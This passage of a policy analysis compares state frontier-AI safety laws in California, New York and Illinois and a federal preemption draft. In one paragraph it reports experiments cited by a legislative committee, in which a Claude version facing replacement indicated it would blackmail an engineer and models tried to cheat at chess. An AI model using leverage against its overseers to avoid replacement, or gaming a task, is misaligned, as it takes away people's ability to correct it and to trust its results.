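| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Published safety plan | Yes, in checkable detail | Kept, but the company sets its own standards | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
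| Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Means of full shutdown | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Dropped | In an earlier text, then dropped | Restored, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | No | As in California |
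| Checks on computing customers | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the provisions dropped after the veto governed how companies must treat a dangerous model, while most of those that survived require disclosure. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer decides for itself which abilities would make a model too risky and what to do about them, then must publish that plan and follow it. A vague plan is easy to follow, and the largest fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to write one.

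The deadlines also make the reporting duty look stronger than it is. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model or its safety controls failed in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires one for a theft or a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies these definitions, so it brings back the 72-hour deadline without SB 1047's broader reporting duty.

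The audit requirement also became narrower. SB 1047's auditors would have judged whether a company had met legal duties that included reasonable care. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that Illinois auditors will check only whether a company has followed its own published plan. The centre still considers this real accountability, provided that companies make commitments concrete enough to audit. Several labs' plans contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find a company in breach of them.

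Later laws kept some of SB 1047's less disputed text almost unchanged. SB 1047 included a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 already contained this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement on California. California also kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, though the legislature still has to fund it.

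### What shortened the wait

| Bill | Introduced | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Under 8 months |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Under 9 months |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | Over 9 months; under 13 with the amendments |
| SB 315 | January 2025 (bill number) | July 2026 | 9 months after SB 53 became law |

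Reusing text from SB 1047 did not make SB 53 pass faster, because both bills followed California's calendar, in which legislators introduce bills in the winter and send them to the governor by September. After the veto, a new bill could reach the governor in about a year at the earliest. The old text may have helped Wiener introduce SB 53 in time for the next session, only 100 days after the veto. That first version contained just SB 1047's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

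The bill's main provisions came after the governor's expert group reported in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The report probably did the most to win his signature, because he had asked for evidence and the bill now came with his own experts' recommendations. But the report does not explain all of the bill's omissions, since it had also discussed independent evaluation of AI models and legislators still removed the audits.

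The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7, a much wider margin than SB 1047 had received, while the Senate's final vote of 29 to 8 was almost the same as its vote on the earlier bill, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

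It is hard to tell whether companies changed their position or legislators changed the bill. By 2025 the leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, as SB 53's findings note, so the law required little more of them. Illinois's SB 315 is a better test because it restored audits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. That is a real change on audits, but the Illinois version is milder than SB 1047's.

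Progress in AI produced new evidence. The committee cited an experiment in which a version of Anthropic's Claude learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. It also cited models that tried to cheat at chess. These findings came after the veto, but the committee also relied on older material, such as a 2023 exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill, although stronger evidence alone should have led to a stronger law. Progress therefore helps explain why legislators returned to the subject, but the terms they agreed on came from bargaining.

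Predictions of imminent superintelligence seem to have neither sped up nor slowed the bill much. The same committee cited *AI 2027* in a footnote, next to an article doubting that such AI would come soon. Five weeks before the Assembly's vote, GPT-5 disappointed people and White House advisers declared the pessimists wrong. The bill's duties did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive, so legislators did not need to settle that question.

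The clearest reuse of existing text came outside California, in New York's RAISE Act. The bill began with the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed to fix this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how their amendments replaced much of the act with California's wording. New York's financial regulator, which wrote the BitLicense, will run a new office to oversee AI developers.

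Illinois legislators numbered SB 315 in January 2025, but its text repeats definitions that California adopted that September, so they must have added that text later. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures repeated by AnIntent, a technology blog.

### Congress and the states

Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) both say that three state laws with the same core may already amount to a national standard, because companies release the same models everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) instead calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork." The disagreement matters in Washington because companies' main argument for preemption is that they cannot follow fifty different laws. The three states' reporting deadlines and audit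 rules differ, but a company could satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

Congress had tried to preempt state laws before it had a federal standard to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December, shortly before Hochul signed RAISE.

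In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes terms much like those in the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish safety frameworks, and a catastrophic risk would again mean more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fines would be much heavier than under the state laws, at up to $1 million a day.

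The draft would also bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version, but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state.

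Senators made a similar complaint about the car bills of 2017, but this draft partly addresses it by pairing the preemption with federal duties and having the preemption expire after three years. Three years is still a long time in AI, and California's legislators noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Congress also has a gentler option, since all three states already let a company meet at least some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois accepts only a standard that includes audits.

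The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. In October, Politico published a confidential rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By early December Congress had passed neither proposal, and the session ends on January 3, 2027.

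Members of Congress and companies kept producing new drafts, which does not fit fatigue as an explanation. Congress stalled over the same question that had stopped the car bills, while the states, which did not have to settle that question, copied one another.

### Lost goodwill or groundwork

Wiener immediately condemned the veto, and Legal Dive quoted him as saying that it left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", especially given the paralysis of Congress. Later events partly support him. SB 1047 would probably have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed published safety plans by a year. It also delayed outside audits by two years, and they will now come through Illinois. No state has adopted the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

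Supporters of the narrower law, SB 53, see it as a beginning, and MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called it a small step that "lays a foundation" for later laws. Illinois added audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, which is early support for that view.

Opponents can argue that the delay produced a better law. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, and computing was getting cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took almost 10<sup>26</sup> calculations but cost only a few tens of millions of dollars. Equally powerful models would soon have fallen outside the bill, and regulators could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million. The veto avoided this kind of lock-in, which Dickinson and Frazier warn about. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead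 of the model's cost, and revenue does not shrink as computing gets cheaper. New York had copied the flaw into RAISE but corrected it before the law took effect.

Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the Illinois audits premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. The objection is serious, given the EU's trouble with late technical standards. Illinois responded by delaying the audits until 2028, an approach similar to the "sunrise" clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend.

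Wiener found more votes for his second bill than for SB 1047, which suggests that the first had not used up legislators' goodwill. The failed bill probably made later legislation easier by providing text and by making disclosure look moderate next to a ban on release. It may also have shown opponents how much they could refuse. Hochul, like Newsom, insisted on narrowing the bill that reached her, and legislators in all three states settled for duties that at least one leading developer would support. Anyone who wants to restore the stronger provisions must now persuade legislators who can reply that they already have a law.
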